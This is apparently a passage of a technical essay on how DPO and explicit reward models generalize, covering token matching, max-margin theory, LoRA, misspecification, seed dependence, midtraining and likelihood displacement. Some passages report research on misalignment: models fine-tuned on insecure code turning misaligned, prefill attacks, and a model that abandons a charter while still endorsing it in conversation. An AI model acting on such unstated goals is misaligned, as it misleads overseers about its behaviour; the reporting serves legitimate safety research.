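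$$c_{kl}(v) = \mathbb{1}[\bar y_k = v_l] - \pi(\bar y_k \mid x, v_{<l}) - \pi(v_l \mid \bar x, \bar y_{<k}) + \sum_t \pi(t \mid \bar x, \bar y_{<k})\,\pi(t \mid x, v_{<l}).$$

The first term is 1 if the two tokens are identical and 0 otherwise. The next two terms subtract the probability of each token appearing in the other's place. The last term measures how much the two next-token distributions overlap. The coefficient lies between −2 and 2 and is positive when the tokens match. When they differ, it is often negative, especially if each would be a likely substitute for the other, as near-synonyms often are.

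Suppose a model can answer a prompt with only four words, "yes", "sure", "no" and "never", with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. It takes one step on a pair in which "yes" beats "no". All the preceding texts are identical, so the change in each word's reward is proportional to the difference between its two coefficients:

| Word | Coefficient against "yes" | Coefficient against "no" | Difference |
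|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.8 |
| sure | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| no | −0.3 | 0.9 | −1.2 |
| never | −0.2 | 0.0 | −0.2 |

The step lowers the rewards for "sure" and "never" by exactly the same amount, even though "sure" means nearly the same as the winner. It therefore doesn't train the model to give "sure" a higher reward than "never".

### Responses made of unseen tokens

Razin and colleagues proved that more training does not help here. Their theorem assumes that the hidden representations are fixed, that every training response is a single token, and that both kinds of model can rank all the training pairs correctly. With a small enough learning rate, gradient descent brings both training losses to zero. But on new pairs whose two tokens never appeared as training responses, the implicit model's accuracy is 0.5 at every step, because it gives both tokens the same reward and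 a tie counts as half correct.

The proof tracks how each row of $U$ changes during training. A training pair moves the winner's row along the prompt's representation and the loser's row the opposite way. The rescaling that makes probabilities sum to one affects both responses equally and cancels. If a token appears in no training response, its row never moves, so the implicit margin between two such tokens stays at zero. Neither better representations nor a different starting matrix changes this result.

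The explicit model's vector $u$, by contrast, is learned by logistic regression on the differences $h_{x,y_w} - h_{x,y_l}$. Its direction converges to that of the max-margin solution $u^*$ for those differences, by the theorem of Soudry and colleagues. After enough steps, the explicit model correctly ranks every new pair that $u^*$ does. Suppose the only training pair prefers "yes" to "no", and the representation of "yes" minus that of "no" is $(2, 0.1)$. Then $u^*$ points in the same direction as $(2, 0.1)$. If "sure" minus "never" is $(1.7, -0.7)$, its dot product with $(2, 0.1)$ is 3.33, which is positive, so the explicit model prefers "sure". If the representations did not reflect the similar meanings of the two pairs, the explicit model could rank the new pair incorrectly.

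Im and Li proved under similar conditions that DPO can generalize well to new prompts, but their test responses were the same as in training. Razin and colleagues' theorem covers new responses. Its one-token assumption is restrictive, because long responses share many common words with the training data. The theorem also assumes fixed hidden representations, which real training usually changes.

### Accuracy on paraphrases

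To test the prediction with longer responses, Razin and colleagues trained all the parameters of four small language models on 80 prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. They wrote four agreeing responses, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and four disagreeing ones, such as "My judgement: no", and always marked the agreeing response as preferred. Both kinds of reward model learned to rank these responses perfectly, including on 40 new prompts.

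The researchers then replaced the responses with paraphrases, such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope". The explicit models' accuracy stayed at 1.0. The implicit models' accuracy was 0.022 on the training prompts and 0.019 on the new ones, so they preferred the disagreeing paraphrase almost every time.

This is far worse than the 0.5 in the theorem. A likely reason is that the exact tie in the four-word example requires the winner and loser to follow identical text. In the experiment, the words before "yes" and "no" differed, so the coefficients no longer cancelled. Against "yes" alone, "sure" has a coefficient of −0.4 and "never" has −0.2, so a paraphrase of the winner can lose more reward than a paraphrase of the loser. The test shows that an implicit model can reverse its ranking on new wording, but it used only two agreeing and two disagreeing paraphrases, and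 a reversal this complete may be rare in varied data.

### Chat, mathematics and code

The larger experiment used six instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and three random seeds for each. Razin and colleagues trained on 2,000 chat pairs from UltraFeedback or 1,000 mathematics pairs from RewardMATH. For the chat models, GPT-4.1 paraphrased the test responses or translated them into French or Spanish, which changed the words but kept the meaning. The average accuracies were:

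| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Same kind of chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same kind of mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit models did better when the test pairs had familiar content in new words. Razin and colleagues think this also explains the result in the first row, since new chat responses resemble the training responses in content more than in wording. The implicit models did as well or better when the subject changed.

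The reversal is clearest on the mathematics pairs from RewardBench, the other benchmark in the fifth row. The explicit models were 47 percentage points more accurate on these pairs after training on mathematics, but the implicit models were 22 points more accurate after training on chat (73.7% against 51.3%). The implicit models also did better on code after either kind of training. Token matching explains why the explicit models do better on new wording, but not why the implicit models do better in new domains, which Razin and colleagues leave unexplained.

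Tests on Llama-3.1-8B ruled out some simpler causes of the difference. The implicit reward depends on the representation at every token and subtracts the reference model's log-probability, while the explicit reward uses only the last token's representation. But an explicit model that averaged all the representations and an implicit model without a reference showed the same pattern as the originals, as did models with other learning rates and values of $\beta$.

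Generative reward models, which have no added scoring layer, provide another check. The language model takes as input the prompt and response, followed by a question about whether the answer is correct, and the reward is the probability of "Yes". After chat training, these models were 66.6% accurate on paraphrased and translated responses, almost the same as the explicit models. The difference thus seems to depend on whether the score comes from a representation of the finished response or from the probabilities of its individual tokens.

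Comparisons of published models suggest the same conclusion but have more confounders. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of reward models across diverse preferences, the implicit reward of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO averaged 55.4. An explicit reward model built on a Llama model of the same generation and size scored 64.7. The two models had different training data, so the gap can't be attributed to the reward formula alone.

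DPO's policy and its implicit reward are the same network, so the policy is as sensitive to exact words as the reward is. Razin and colleagues suggest this may be one reason DPO sometimes does worse than reinforcement learning with an explicit reward model. Ranking accuracy is only weak evidence for this explanation, since Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that the accuracy of DPO's implicit reward was a poor predictor of the quality of the text its policy wrote.

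### Does the implicit model struggle because it must also generate?

Earlier researchers had offered another explanation. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one. An implicit reward model is also a generator, so it would have the harder task if it had to learn to produce correct answers to recognize them.

Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Such a route is easy to check but generally hard to find. They trained Pythia-1B on 1,000 networks of ten points, each with a correct route as the winner and an incorrect one as the loser. On 200 new networks, the implicit models ranked 99.3% of the pairs correctly and the explicit models 98.0%. When the researchers sampled routes from the implicit models, one for each training and test network, none was correct.

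They also proved that an implicit model can score every correct answer at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one while the total probability of correct answers grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. This factor doesn't depend on the length of the prompt, so a model that rarely generates a correct answer to a long problem can still recognize one. But with $\delta = 1$ and the experiment's $\beta$ of 0.01, the factor is $e^{100}$, which is so large that the experiment is stronger evidence against the rival explanation than the theorem is. The experiment also fits the token-matching account, because the training and test routes consisted of the same ten numbers, so the implicit models were not tested on new words.

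### Margins in deep networks

The theorem about unseen tokens assumes that only the last layer is trained. When every layer is trained, the score is no longer linear in the parameters, and the max-margin solution takes a different form. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, studied networks in which multiplying all the parameters by a positive number $c$ multiplies the output by $c^L$. An $L$-layer network with no constant offsets has this property if it uses the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

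Doubling the parameters of such a network multiplies every margin by $2^L$ without changing a single ranking. Lyu and Li therefore divide the smallest margin by $\|\theta\|^L$, which gives the normalized margin. They proved that once the loss falls below a threshold, a smoothed version of the normalized margin never decreases. Any direction that the parameters approach satisfies the first-order optimality conditions of the problem

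$$\min_\theta \|\theta\|^2 \quad\text{subject to a margin of at least 1 on every example.}$$

In a linear model, only the max-margin solution satisfies these conditions. In a deep network, many points can satisfy them, and some may have margins far below the largest possible. The theorem doesn't determine which of these points a training run approaches.

The networks behind language models are not homogeneous, partly because they have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, extended the result to networks that are nearly homogeneous at large parameter values, including some with residual connections. Their theorem requires a lower starting loss, and how low depends on how far the network is from homogeneous.

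Even the original threshold is strict for preference training. With the logistic loss, the losses over all examples must sum to less than $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, so the average loss over 2,000 pairs must be below 0.00035. Razin and colleagues trained their reward models until they ranked nearly all their pairs correctly, but an average loss just below 0.04 is still about a hundred times too high. Kruzhilov's DPO runs, with losses above 0.5, were much further from the threshold. Progress beyond the threshold is also slow. Lyu and Li trained an image classifier with a constant learning rate for 10,000 epochs, and its normalized margin was still growing.

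### Sparse solutions from products of weights

The theorem of Lyu and Li shows how changing the parameterization can favour different features, even when the model can express exactly the same rankings. Suppose each weight in the linear model, one for quality and one for length, is the product of two trainable numbers, $w_i = u_i v_i$. This model is homogeneous with $L = 2$. For a given $w_i$, the minimum of $u_i^2 + v_i^2$ is $2|w_i|$, reached when $u_i$ and $v_i$ have the same absolute value. Minimizing the squared L2 norm of the trainable numbers is therefore the same as minimizing the L1 norm of the weights, and solutions with a small L1 norm tend to use few features. Theorists call such models diagonal networks, and they were among the early extensions of the linear max-margin theorem, according to *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*.

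Suppose the winner of the only training pair is one point better and two points longer. Each weight is the product of two trainable numbers that start at 0.1, so both weights start at 0.01. Each number grows at a rate proportional to the other number in its product and to the feature difference. With very small steps, the length weight has therefore grown by a factor of $k^2$ by the time the quality weight has grown by a factor of $k$. At a margin of 1, the quality weight is about 0.07 and the length weight is about 0.47. Ordinary gradient descent, which trains the weights directly, starts from zero and reaches the same margin with a quality weight of 0.2 and a length weight of 0.4.

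The product model relies more on length and gives a new pair of $(1, -0.8)$ a margin of −0.30, compared with −0.12 for the ordinary model. If the training winner is two points better and one point longer, the product model's weights are $(0.47, 0.07)$. It then gives a new pair of $(1, -1.5)$ a margin of 0.36, compared with 0.10 for the ordinary model. Products of weights thus strengthen whichever feature differs most in the training pairs, and the effect grows with the number of factors. For a product of $L$ numbers, the quantity to minimize is the sum of $|w_i|^{2/L}$, which penalizes spreading weight over several features even more.

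### Low-rank adapters and full fine-tuning

LoRA applies the same idea to matrices. It adds a product $BA$ to a frozen weight matrix, where $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows, so the change has rank at most $r$. In the usual setup, $A$ starts at random values and $B$ at zero.

Early in training, LoRA and full fine-tuning should select similar solutions. Full fine-tuning with gradient descent changes a weight matrix by $-\eta G$, where $G$ is the gradient for the whole matrix. LoRA's first step changes only $B$, because $B$ starts at zero and the gradient for $A$ contains $B$ as a factor. This changes the weight matrix by $-\eta\, G A^\top A$. If the entries of $A$ are independent, with mean zero and equal variance, $A^\top A$ is on average a multiple of the identity matrix. LoRA's average step then points in the same direction as full fine-tuning's, with random errors that shrink as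 the rank $r$ grows.

Later, once $B$ is no longer small compared with $A$, the product form matters. For a given change in the matrix, the smallest total of the squared entries of $A$ and $B$ is twice the sum of the change's singular values. LoRA therefore tends toward changes with a few strong patterns, in addition to its fixed cap on their number. In the previous section's matrix example, gradient descent and idealized Muon each use both patterns, while the solution with the smallest sum of singular values uses only the stronger one. This describes the limit, which a short preference run may never get close to.

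LoRA may also affect how strongly DPO depends on exact words. Common setups freeze the unembedding matrix $U$, so training changes token probabilities only through the hidden representations. In the token-matching coefficient, the similarity between two tokens' rows of $U$ then replaces the all-or-nothing test of whether the tokens are identical. If synonyms have similar rows, training on "yes" could raise the reward of "sure". Razin and colleagues trained all the parameters, so they didn't test this.

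LoRA did remove the gap between Adam and Muon in the mathematics experiment by Qu and colleagues. But that experiment used ordinary fine-tuning and measured correct answers on a single benchmark, so it is only indirect evidence about how a preference-tuned model ranks unfamiliar responses.

### When the policy cannot express the true reward

The parameterization also matters when a model can't fit the preferences. DPO's derivation assumes a tabular policy, one that can set the probability of every response independently. But Gopalan explains in *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator* that the possible rewards for all prompts and responses vary in far more ways than a model with several billion weights can represent.

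*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* describes the consequence geometrically. A reward function is a point in a space with one dimension for each combination of prompt and response. The implicit rewards that a policy can express form a much lower-dimensional surface in this space, a manifold. With unlimited data from judges who follow the Bradley–Terry model, DPO chooses the policy that minimizes

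$$\sum_{i,j} n_{ij}\; \mathrm{KL}\big(P^*_{ij} \,\|\, P^\theta_{ij}\big),$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of comparisons between responses $i$ and $j$, $P^*_{ij}$ is the true chance that $i$ wins, and $P^\theta_{ij}$ is the chance according to the implicit reward. In other words, DPO projects the true reward onto the manifold. If the true reward lies on the manifold, the projection finds it whatever the counts are. If it doesn't, the counts determine which errors are expensive and therefore where the projection ends up.

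The paper's counterexample has one prompt and three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, so the second response is the best. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It starts at $\theta = 0$ with equal probabilities and an expected reward of 2. Raising the first response's probability necessarily lowers the second's. With $\beta = 10$, DPO ends at these policies when one kind of comparison makes up nearly all the data:

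| Dominant comparison | $\theta$ | First response | Second response | Third response | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and third | 0.10 | 0.367 | 0.301 | 0.332 | 1.97 |
| First and second | −0.05 | 0.317 | 0.350 | 0.333 | 2.02 |
| Second and third | −0.20 | 0.269 | 0.402 | 0.329 | 2.07 |

In the first row the judges correctly prefer the first response to the third. DPO learns this preference, but can do so only by making the best response the least likely. Setting the derivative of the loss at $\theta = 0$ to zero shows that this reversal begins when comparisons of the first and third responses are only about 3.6 times as common as each of the other two kinds.

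In this example, reinforcement learning with an accurate reward model would end near $\theta = -0.05$. If it finds the optimum, it can't lower the expected reward in any policy class, because the starting policy has no KL penalty, and a policy with a lower reward would also have a positive penalty and so score worse than the starting policy. The example also adds to the coverage results of Song and colleagues by showing that global coverage doesn't guarantee that DPO finds the best policy. Global coverage holds here because every response starts with a probability of one third, so no policy can make a response more than three times as likely.

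A model with billions of parameters can usually fit every pair in a dataset of ordinary size, so this kind of error may not appear in the training loss. But a change that fits those pairs can still shift the rewards of other responses in the wrong direction, and the changes training makes depend on which pairs developers collected.

The paper's remedy, AuxDPO, adds a trainable number to the reward of each training response. A penalty pushes these numbers toward combinations that, for small policy changes, would not alter the solution of reinforcement learning. In the counterexample, adding 1.5 to the first two rewards and nothing to the third lets the model match the true reward gaps exactly at $\theta = -0.05$, whatever the comparison counts are.

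The researchers trained three language models on UltraFeedback and tested them on RewardBench v2, a different set of preference pairs. Accuracy relative to the starting model changed by +14.3%, +14.1% and −8.2% with DPO, and by +32.4%, +43.3% and +18.4% with AuxDPO. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult academic questions, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy was 25.4% before the same training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. These gains are consistent with the theory, but AuxDPO's added numbers can also absorb part of each training margin, so the policy may have moved less. Comparing the two methods at equal distance from the reference policy would separate this effect from that of correcting the projection.

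## How much depends on where training starts?

Soudry and colleagues' theorem implies that gradient descent on a linear model with separable pairs approaches the same max-margin direction from any starting weights. Yet Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models trained on the same preference data often chose different responses if they came from different pretraining runs. The two results are compatible because the theorem compares linear models that share the same fixed features and train forever, while real runs use nonlinear networks, inherit their features from pretraining, and stop early.

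### What the starting model contributes

DPO removes one kind of dependence on the starting model, because its implicit reward measures change from the reference policy and so is zero for every response when training begins. But in the linearized regime, the features are gradients computed at the starting weights, so different starting models still have different features.

Suppose two pretrained models learn from the same pair, whose winner is one point better and two points longer. The difference is $(1, 2)$ in the first model's features. The second model represents length a quarter as strongly, so its difference is $(1, 0.5)$. Gradient descent from zero makes each model's weights proportional to its difference. On a new pair whose better response is one point better and 0.8 points shorter, the first model's margin is proportional to $1 - 2 \times 0.8 = -0.6$ and the second's to $1 - 0.5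 \times 0.2 = 0.9$. The two models rank the new pair in opposite ways, although each has reached the max-margin direction for its own features.

Early stopping matters even when the features are the same. For example, a log-linear policy might start from a reference with a weight of 1 on flattery and 0 on quality and length, then train with $\beta = 1$ on the ten quality-and-length pairs from earlier. If the two responses in each pair are equally flattering, training leaves the flattery weight at 1. Suppose a new prompt has two equally long responses, one of which is a point better but three points less flattering than the other. After seven steps, the quality weight is 1.05, and the policy is about seven times as likely to give the flattering response as the better one. After 1,000 steps, the quality weight is 5.5, and the better response is about twelve times as likely. The starting preference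 is outweighed only because the other weights grow, and a typical DPO run stops long before they have grown this much.

In deep networks, the starting point can have a permanent effect. In the previous section's model, each weight is a product of two trainable numbers. If both numbers for length start at exactly zero, their gradients are zero and the model never learns to use length. The same happens with quality if its two numbers start at zero instead. Both runs can fit the pair perfectly, and both end at points that satisfy Lyu and Li's optimality conditions. Exact zeros are an extreme case, but *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), whose experiments include fine-tuning language models, found that small differences in initial conditions can also strongly affect the course of training.

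### Fixed and changing features

Theorists call training lazy when the gradient features stay nearly constant and rich when they change substantially. The linearized regime describes lazy training. An explicit reward model with a frozen network is lazy by construction, since training changes only its scoring layer. When developers train the whole network, the scale of its starting weights helps determine whether training is lazy or rich.

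The product model makes this visible. Let all four trainable numbers start at the same value, and measure rewards relative to the start, as DPO does. Train with very small steps on the pair $(1, 2)$ until its margin is 1:

| Starting value | Change in quality weight | Change in length weight | Growth of the numbers for length | Margin of $(1,-0.8)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.2% | −0.12 |
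| 1 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 19% | −0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.47 | 6.9-fold | −0.32 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.50 | 707-fold | −0.40 |

When the parameters start at 10, they barely move during training. The gradient features are proportional to the parameters, so they barely change either, and the solution matches that of an ordinary linear model. When the parameters start at 0.001, the features grow by a large factor. The length feature grows faster than the others, and the solution relies almost entirely on length.

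The same reasoning applies to any network in which multiplying the parameters by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^L$. The gradients then grow by a factor of $c^{L-1}$, so a given change in the output needs a parameter change smaller by this factor. Relative to the parameters, the change is smaller by a factor of $c^L$. With $L = 2$, starting with parameters ten times larger makes the relative change about a hundred times smaller, as in the first two rows of the table.

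Preference training starts from pretrained weights, and developers don't normally change their scale. But in DPO, $\beta$ has an effect similar to that of the scale. With a smaller $\beta$, the policy must move further to reach a given margin, which makes the features more likely to change.

Rich training can also widen the gap between features that pretraining left strong and those it left weak. Suppose the product model's numbers start at 0.1 for quality and 0.001 for length. When the training margin reaches 1, the quality weight has grown by 0.98 and the length weight by 0.01, even though the training responses differed more in length. The margin on the new pair is then 0.97. The length weight would overtake the quality weight only once the training margin reached about 300.

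### Underspecification

The general name for the problem comes from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). A training pipeline is underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Arbitrary choices such as the random seed then determine which model it returns. The paper's simplest example is a set of linear equations with more unknowns than equations, like $x + 2y = 5$.

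Underspecification differs from structural failure, in which the training data reward the wrong behaviour. For example, a skin cancer classifier relied on surgical ink because doctors had drawn around the lesions they thought were cancerous. The ink improved predictions on data of this kind, so training favoured models that used it. Similarly, a reward model that favours longer answers is a structural failure if judges really do choose them regardless of quality, but the problem is underspecified if length and quality predict the judges' choices equally well.

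Retraining helps to distinguish underspecification from structural failure, because underspecification should make identically trained models differ, while structural failure should give them the same defects. D'Amour and colleagues therefore trained models that differed only in details that leave held-out accuracy intact, such as the seed. They then gave the models stress tests, which probe behaviour that ordinary held-out data do not. The stress-test results varied between models in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

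### Five pretraining seeds and five fine-tuning seeds

In 2023, Eisenstein, a co-author of that work, and other researchers applied the method to reward models in the experiment described earlier, with 25 models per task and size. They trained T5 language models of three sizes to score summaries of Reddit posts, helpfulness in dialogue, and whether a summary is faithful to its source. Within each task and size, the models' held-out accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points.

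These are the rates at which two reward models picked the same response as the best of 16, where chance would be about 6%:

| Task | Parameters | Same pretraining seed | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 220 million | 69.5% | 44.7% |
| Summaries | 770 million | 65.1% | 39.4% |
| Summaries | 3 billion | 56.7% | 40.0% |
| Helpfulness | 220 million | 62.0% | 40.6% |
| Helpfulness | 770 million | 57.9% | 41.3% |
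| Helpfulness | 3 billion | 54.7% | 43.6% |

Changing the pretraining seed always lowered agreement, by 11 to 26 points. The fine-tuning seed mattered too, and more so in larger models. At 3 billion parameters, two models from the same pretraining run disagreed on over 40% of prompts.

When two reward models pick different responses from the same 16, the disagreement may not matter much, because the two responses may be almost equally good. Reward scores help show how much it matters. With the largest summarization models, picking the best of 16 raised the average score from 0.67 to 2.45, as scored by the model that made the picks. Models with the same pretraining seed gave those picks an average of 2.26, which is 89% of the improvement, and models with other pretraining seeds gave them 2.02, which is 76%. Most of what a reward model learned was therefore common to all seeds, but about a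 quarter of the apparent gain was not.

Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per prompt every 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. The rankings became less similar during training, especially when the KL penalty was weak. Reward models with different pretraining seeds agreed less than those that shared one. The policy was moving toward responses unlike the reward models' training data, and the preference pairs constrained the reward models less on those responses.

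These differences may not come from initialization alone, because the pretraining seed also determined which text each model saw, and no run got through the whole corpus once. Comparing seeds also misses any bias that the seeds share. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of preferred answers and 8% of rejected ones were lists, so the labels didn't favour lists directly. Yet for three of the five reward models, the policies trained on them answered with lists about half the time after reinforcement learning, as did the policy trained on all five together. This looks like a tendency of the training procedure that several seeds had in common.

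### Ten scoring layers on one network

The ten reward models in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* come closer to isolating the effect of initialization. The researchers first trained Gemma-2B-IT, a small instruction-tuned model, with one scoring layer. They then froze the network, attached nine more layers, and trained all ten for half an epoch. Each forward pass produced all ten scores, so every layer saw the same pairs in the same order, and the nine added layers differed only in their starting weights.

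This is the setting of the max-margin theorem, yet on four benchmarks the median variance among the ten scores for a preferred response was above 3. The paper attributes the disagreement to limited data and randomness in the optimization, but the short training run is enough to explain much of it. AdamW moves each weight by at most about the learning rate per step. With a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ that decayed along a cosine curve over 2,060 steps, a weight could move by only about 0.01 in total. In a layer with 2,048 inputs, common initialization schemes produce starting weights of about this size, so much of the random start would have remained. Longer training on the same features should bring the layers closer together.

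### Separating initial weights from the order of the data

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, separated the two things a pretraining seed controls. They trained 278 small transformers on statements about the distances, angles and other relations between 5,175 cities, identified only by number. They then fine-tuned each model on a new task about angles. Each fine-tuning example used four cities, either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, and the test examples mixed the two groups.

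The final pretraining losses fell within a 5% band. After fine-tuning, median accuracy on familiar combinations of cities was 89%, but accuracy on mixed groups ranged from 7% to 50%. The pretraining seed accounted for 90% of the variance in one experiment (7 pretrained models with 14 fine-tuning seeds each) and 74% in another (43 models with 10 seeds each).

To find the source, Yang and Park paired the initial weights from each of ten runs with the data orders from the other nine and pretrained all 90 combinations. A run's original score was almost uncorrelated with how well its initial weights did with other data orders (−0.12) or how well its data order did with other initial weights (0.02). The scores depended on the representation that the weights and data order produced together.

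Two interventions support this explanation. Training two poor models to imitate the internal states of a good one raised their accuracy on mixed groups to 27% and 28%. Training them to imitate the good model's outputs left their accuracy at about 7%. So two models can behave almost identically before fine-tuning and still generalize differently afterwards.

The other intervention keeps features nearly fixed during fine-tuning. Under ordinary fine-tuning, models with poor representations fitted the new task by reshaping them, which hid the difference between good and poor models on familiar examples. When Yang and Park added a penalty for changing the internal states, accuracy on familiar examples ranged from 10% to 86%. Its correlation with accuracy on mixed groups rose from 0.51 to 0.67, so a good fit became better evidence that a model would generalize.

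The task has a correct answer and involves no preferences, so the percentages don't carry over to DPO. A smaller experiment with public language models had a similar result. Ten versions of Pythia-410M that differed only in their pretraining seed learned the same invented facts, but their accuracy at combining two facts about new people ranged from 30% to 54%.

### Different base models and different checkpoints

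Developers choose between model families more often than between seeds of one model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on the same preference pairs with the same settings. They scored every token in the vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama models ranked words about agency, such as "freedom" and "success", relatively higher, while the Gemma models favoured words about communion, such as "love" and "friendship". The underlying language models differed in the same way before any reward training.

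The gap was widest at the start of reward training, narrowed over the first 4,000 steps or so and then stabilized. In the experiments with different amounts of data, it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs to largely remove the difference between Llama and Gemma. A similar gap between Qwen and the other two did not close even with that many. Few pairs have one-word answers about values, so the data probably contain little direct information about these rankings. The experiment shows that the base model matters, but not which aspect of it, because Llama and Gemma differ in architecture, size and training data as well as in their initial weights.

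The checkpoint where fine-tuning starts can also matter, even when the checkpoints share the same initialization. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared checkpoints from single pretraining runs of OLMo 3, an open language model. They fine-tuned the checkpoints on insecure code, which can make a model misaligned on unrelated questions. Some checkpoints became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction of the effect changed several times over pretraining.

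In another test, Wen and colleagues gave two checkpoints the same general post-training, including 1,000 safety examples. The checkpoint from 4.5 trillion tokens resisted 53% of attacks in which the attacker writes the opening words of a harmful answer, while the one from 4.9 trillion tokens resisted 21%. The researchers had picked these two because they differed consistently on simpler tests, so the gap between two arbitrary checkpoints would probably be smaller. Initialization can't explain any of the gap, since both checkpoints began from the same weights.

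### Changing the start on purpose

Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which a model trains on more documents. It lets researchers change the model that fine-tuning starts from while keeping the pretrained weights and the fine-tuning data the same. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) midtrained two models on different documents about the same cheese preferences. One model's documents explained the preferences by affordability, and the other's explained them by support for American products. Both models were then fine-tuned on identical chats about cheese, and each went on to apply the value from its own documents to other choices.

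In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how durable the effects of earlier training are, using models that assigned crews to trading voyages. Some models were first trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. All were then fine-tuned on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the models trained on charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and those trained on profit documents chose profit 92% of the time. Because the fine-tuning data fitted both motives equally well, the difference came from where fine-tuning started.

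Then the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model chose profit 46% of the time. So few examples were enough because nothing else in the fine-tuning data opposed them, much as the single short-winner pair eventually determined the length weight in the ten-pair example. In conversation, the charter model still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

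The fine-tuning method also affected how much of the starting motive survived. In a different model, charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points over a control after supervised fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that the effects of midtraining on misaligned documents tended to disappear once a model had been trained to reason. Neither result involves DPO. DPO usually changes a model less than a long reinforcement-learning run does, so it may preserve more of the starting model's tendencies.

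## Where does probability go among responses that no pair mentions?

In the earlier three-response example, the preference loss allowed almost all the probability to end up on a response that no judge had compared with anything. Something similar happens in real training. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term likelihood displacement for cases where the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls along with the preference loss. A preferred response often stays more likely than the rejected one, and the probability they both lose goes to responses outside the pair. The displacement is benign if those responses are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

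### A three-word example

A language model represents the text so far as a vector called the hidden state. Each token's logit is the dot product of this vector with the token's row of the unembedding matrix. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and rescaling the results to sum to one.

Suppose a model can answer only "No", "Never" or "Yes", with the fixed token vectors $(2,1)$, $(2,0)$ and $(0,3)$. If the hidden state is $(2,0)$, the logits are 4, 4 and 0, so "Yes" is very unlikely. The only preference pair prefers "No" to "Never". The log ratio of their probabilities is the dot product of the hidden state with $(2,1) - (2,0) = (0,1)$, so each gradient step moves the hidden state along $(0,1)$. With $\beta = 0.1$, this gives:

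| Distance moved | No | Never | Yes | Margin | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.009 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.1 | 0.644 |
| 2 | 0.468 | 0.063 | 0.468 | 0.2 | 0.598 |
| 3 | 0.118 | 0.006 | 0.876 | 0.3 | 0.554 |

The margin grows throughout, but the probability of "No" peaks at about 0.67 and then falls toward zero. Moving one unit along $(0,1)$ raises each token's logit by its second coordinate, which is 3 for "Yes", 1 for "No" and 0 for "Never". "No" gains probability only while its coordinate is above the probability-weighted average of all three. This average starts at 0.52 and passes 1 as "Yes" becomes more probable.

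This model is a log-linear policy, with the token vectors as features and the hidden state as the parameters. The feature difference points in the direction $(0,1)$, which is also the max-margin direction because there is only one pair. As training continues, the loss approaches zero and the model answers "Yes" almost every time.

The result is different if the model stores an independent logit for each response in a table. A DPO step then adds an amount $\delta$ to the winner's logit, subtracts $\delta$ from the loser's and leaves the others unchanged. The winner's exponential grows by a factor of $e^\delta$ and the sum of all the exponentials grows by at most that factor, so the winner's probability can't fall. At the loss in the last row, 0.554, the table gives "No" a probability of 0.95 and "Yes" 0.004. Responses outside the pair keep their ratios to one another. As *ExPO* (2025) points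 out, lowering one independent logit raises every other response's probability in proportion to its current value.

### Training on a single prompt

Razin and colleagues found the same collapse in real language models. They used prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement, to be answered in one token. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers and then ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. The table gives the probability of the preferred word before DPO and after its largest fall during training, averaged over ten prompts:

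| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Before | After | Notable words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 | 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
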